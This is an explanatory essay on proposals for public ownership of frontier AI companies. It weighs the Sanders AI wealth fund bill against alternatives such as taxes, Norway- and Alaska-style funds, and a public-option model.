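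If dropping the test caused only $150 million in harm, society would lose $50 million on the test under private ownership but gain $100 million on the chips, making private ownership $50 million better overall. Which form of ownership is better depends on how much harm the rules miss and how much useful effort public managers fail to make.

Hart and colleagues conclude that the case for public provision is stronger when cost-cutting does serious damage that contracts can't prevent, and weaker when innovation matters a great deal. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, so their model doesn't clearly favor public or private ownership. The model also concerns services the government buys, whereas AI developers sell mostly to private customers.

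In this model, ownership is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A 5 percent nonvoting stake in OpenAI would not give the government that right, so the argument does not support the dividend version. It better supports the Sanders bill, under which managers would still own shares and want to improve the chips, while federal directors could vote to keep the test. This would combine the advantages of both forms of ownership, provided the directors could tell harmful savings from harmless ones and wanted to block the harmful ones.

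*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a response to the 1997 paper, attributes public managers' weak incentives to the state being more likely to cover their losses. The Sanders bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still use other money. NOTUS noted that a federal stake would arguably increase the incentives for a bailout. A developer that expected a bailout would have less reason to control its costs.

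### Who counts the harm

A government that owned half of the developer would gain $50 million from dropping the safety test. If it also counted the $300 million in harm to the public, it would vote to keep the test. With a 5 percent stake, it would gain only $5 million and would vote the same way, but it would probably lose the vote. On this reasoning, a larger stake gives a public-spirited government more power without changing what it wants.

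The argument's weak point is its assumption that the officials who vote the shares take the harm into account. If they are accountable only for the fund's value, they will consider only the $50 million gain.

Both sides cite Norway. In their critique, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that Norway's holdings in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that depending on them has held back the government's climate policy. Wilkins and Tucker reply that Norway's wealth fund has instructions to press more than 7,000 companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. They also say it uses its shares to limit executives' pay, but they give no evidence of how much companies changed as a result.

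The two sides are partly describing different holdings. Bruenig distinguishes the wealth fund, which owns small stakes in many companies, from the 67 percent of the oil company Equinor that the Norwegian state owns directly. The fund invests only abroad, so Norway doesn't regulate most of the companies the fund presses to change, and no single company matters much to the fund's value. Equinor is closer to what Sanders proposes, because the state has a large stake in a company it also regulates. Norway's dependence on oil also comes from its 78 percent tax on oil profits.

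Spending the dividend would create another interest. For the government to pay out $350 billion a year from dividends on half the shares, the AI companies would have to distribute $700 billion, since the other shareholders would receive the same amount. They are nowhere near that. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal projections showed losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Wilkins and Tucker expect the government to receive only tens of billions a year. Even $35 billion would come to about $100 per American, compared with $1,000 from $350 billion.

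If Congress promised payments of $1,000, the commission would be under pressure to favor whatever brought in cash. A promise of $100 would create less pressure, but it would also weaken the case for the fund as a way to share wealth. Alaska's yearly payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) blames the payment's fluctuations on the state government, which draws on the fund for its own budget. People whose payments shrink can see the loss and complain about it, but people harmed by a model that was released too early seldom can.

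Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) sees a contradiction in the bill, since directors who vote against a company's financial interests also shrink the fund. This is a drawback, but it doesn't make the bill incoherent. Wilkins and Tucker regard the money as a fairly small part of the reason to hold shares. A commission that accepted smaller payments in return for safer models would be doing what Sanders wants, though voters would have to accept the smaller payments too.

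### Critics who want different things

Nat Purser, writing for Public Knowledge, objects that a federal shareholder would regulate too little. Bruenig replies that critics of state ownership contradict themselves by portraying the state as a greedy capitalist when they want to predict lax rules and as a "doddering central planner" when they want to predict meddling. He argues that the outcome depends on the officials' goals.

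He is right that neither outcome is inevitable, but the two predictions are compatible because they concern different decisions. A government could approve its company's models too easily to raise the share price, and also interfere in where the company builds data centers to win votes.

The libertarian Cato Institute makes both predictions. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules against a company the government owns, and that a president may press the company to serve political goals. They also worry that the government could gain influence over what chatbots tell people and access to users' data. Unlike Public Knowledge, Cato wants the government to have less power over AI in general. Their *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (2026) asks Congress to reject federal stakes and to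 limit the use of export controls, procurement and informal pressure to pick winners.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries more about control than about lax rules. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he warned of "corporate-government fusion" and of a central government AI that could "curate reality". Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist who admires Sanders, argues in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Trump's conduct shows why the federal government should not be directly involved in running private businesses.

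Bruenig's answer to Baker also applies to Sacks's argument. Trump has pressured private companies without owning them, and he has done little with the state companies he already controls, such as Amtrak and the Postal Service. But a president who wanted to shape opinion would be more tempted to use a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult than a railroad or a mail service, so Trump's restraint toward Amtrak is weak evidence that he would leave an AI company alone.

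Separating ownership from regulation would do the most to address Purser's objection, because it would keep the people responsible for the shares away from safety decisions. It would address Cato's concern about favored companies but not its broader objection to federal power. It would do little to address Sacks's or Baker's objections, since the president could still influence the company through whichever body held the shares.

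Supporters of the bill offer some safeguards. Commissioners could not own AI shares and would have to wait five years before working for an AI company. At most four of the seven could belong to one party. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the commission is modeled on the Federal Reserve, but after *Slaughter* its members would probably lack protection from dismissal. Wilkins and Tucker admit that some governments would defer to management and others might use the shares for private gain, and they want Congress to oversee the votes.

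### Sharing the gains through taxes

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would pursue the senator's two aims separately, using taxes to share the money and other public policies to shape the technology. A tax can collect nearly the same amount as a passive shareholding. A 5 percent shareholder has a claim to 5 percent of profits after the 21 percent corporate tax, or just under 4 cents of each dollar of pre-tax profit. Raising the tax rate to 25 percent would bring in about the same. Matching the Sanders bill's 50 percent would require a rate of about 60 percent.

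| Way of sharing the gains | What it depends on | Money while developers make losses? | Reason to favor one developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | OpenAI's dividends, or selling the shares | Only by selling shares | Yes |
| 50% stakes under the Sanders bill | Dividends from all covered companies | None from those making losses | Little among covered companies |
| Higher tax on all corporate profits | Profits across the economy | Yes, from other companies | Little |
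| Tax on data centers' energy | Electricity use | Yes | Little |
| Higher capital gains tax | Investors' profits when they sell | Yes, if share prices have risen | Little |

Nathan Sanders and Schneier mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax data centers' energy use. The revenue could be modest. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data center running all year would pay about $88 million, so raising $35 billion would take roughly 400 of them. A higher rate would raise more and discourage wasteful use, but the government would then have a reason to welcome new data centers. Taxing AI alone can therefore also make a government depend on the industry's growth, as Norway's oil taxes do. A tax on profits across the economy would reduce that dependence.

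*Free Exchange* points out that with taxes, governments also don't have to guess which companies will benefit most from AI. Some of the industry might support taxes too, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Roll Call.

The best argument for shares over taxes is that they may last longer. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* argues that payments funded by AI profits last only as long as they stay politically popular. A permanent fund might be harder to abolish than a tax, but Congress could amend the Sanders fund by ordinary law, and Alaska's experience suggests that politicians can cut the payments while leaving the fund in place.

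Supporters of the Sanders bill regard votes in AI companies as the main point of owning shares, and a tax gives the public no votes. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would influence the industry through regulation and a "public option", meaning AI models that public institutions build and run in competition with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that performs worse than the best commercial systems but is much more transparent. A public option need not earn a profit, so it would create less financial bias than shares in OpenAI. The government would still be competing in a market it regulates, so the agency that built the public model should not approve its rivals' models.
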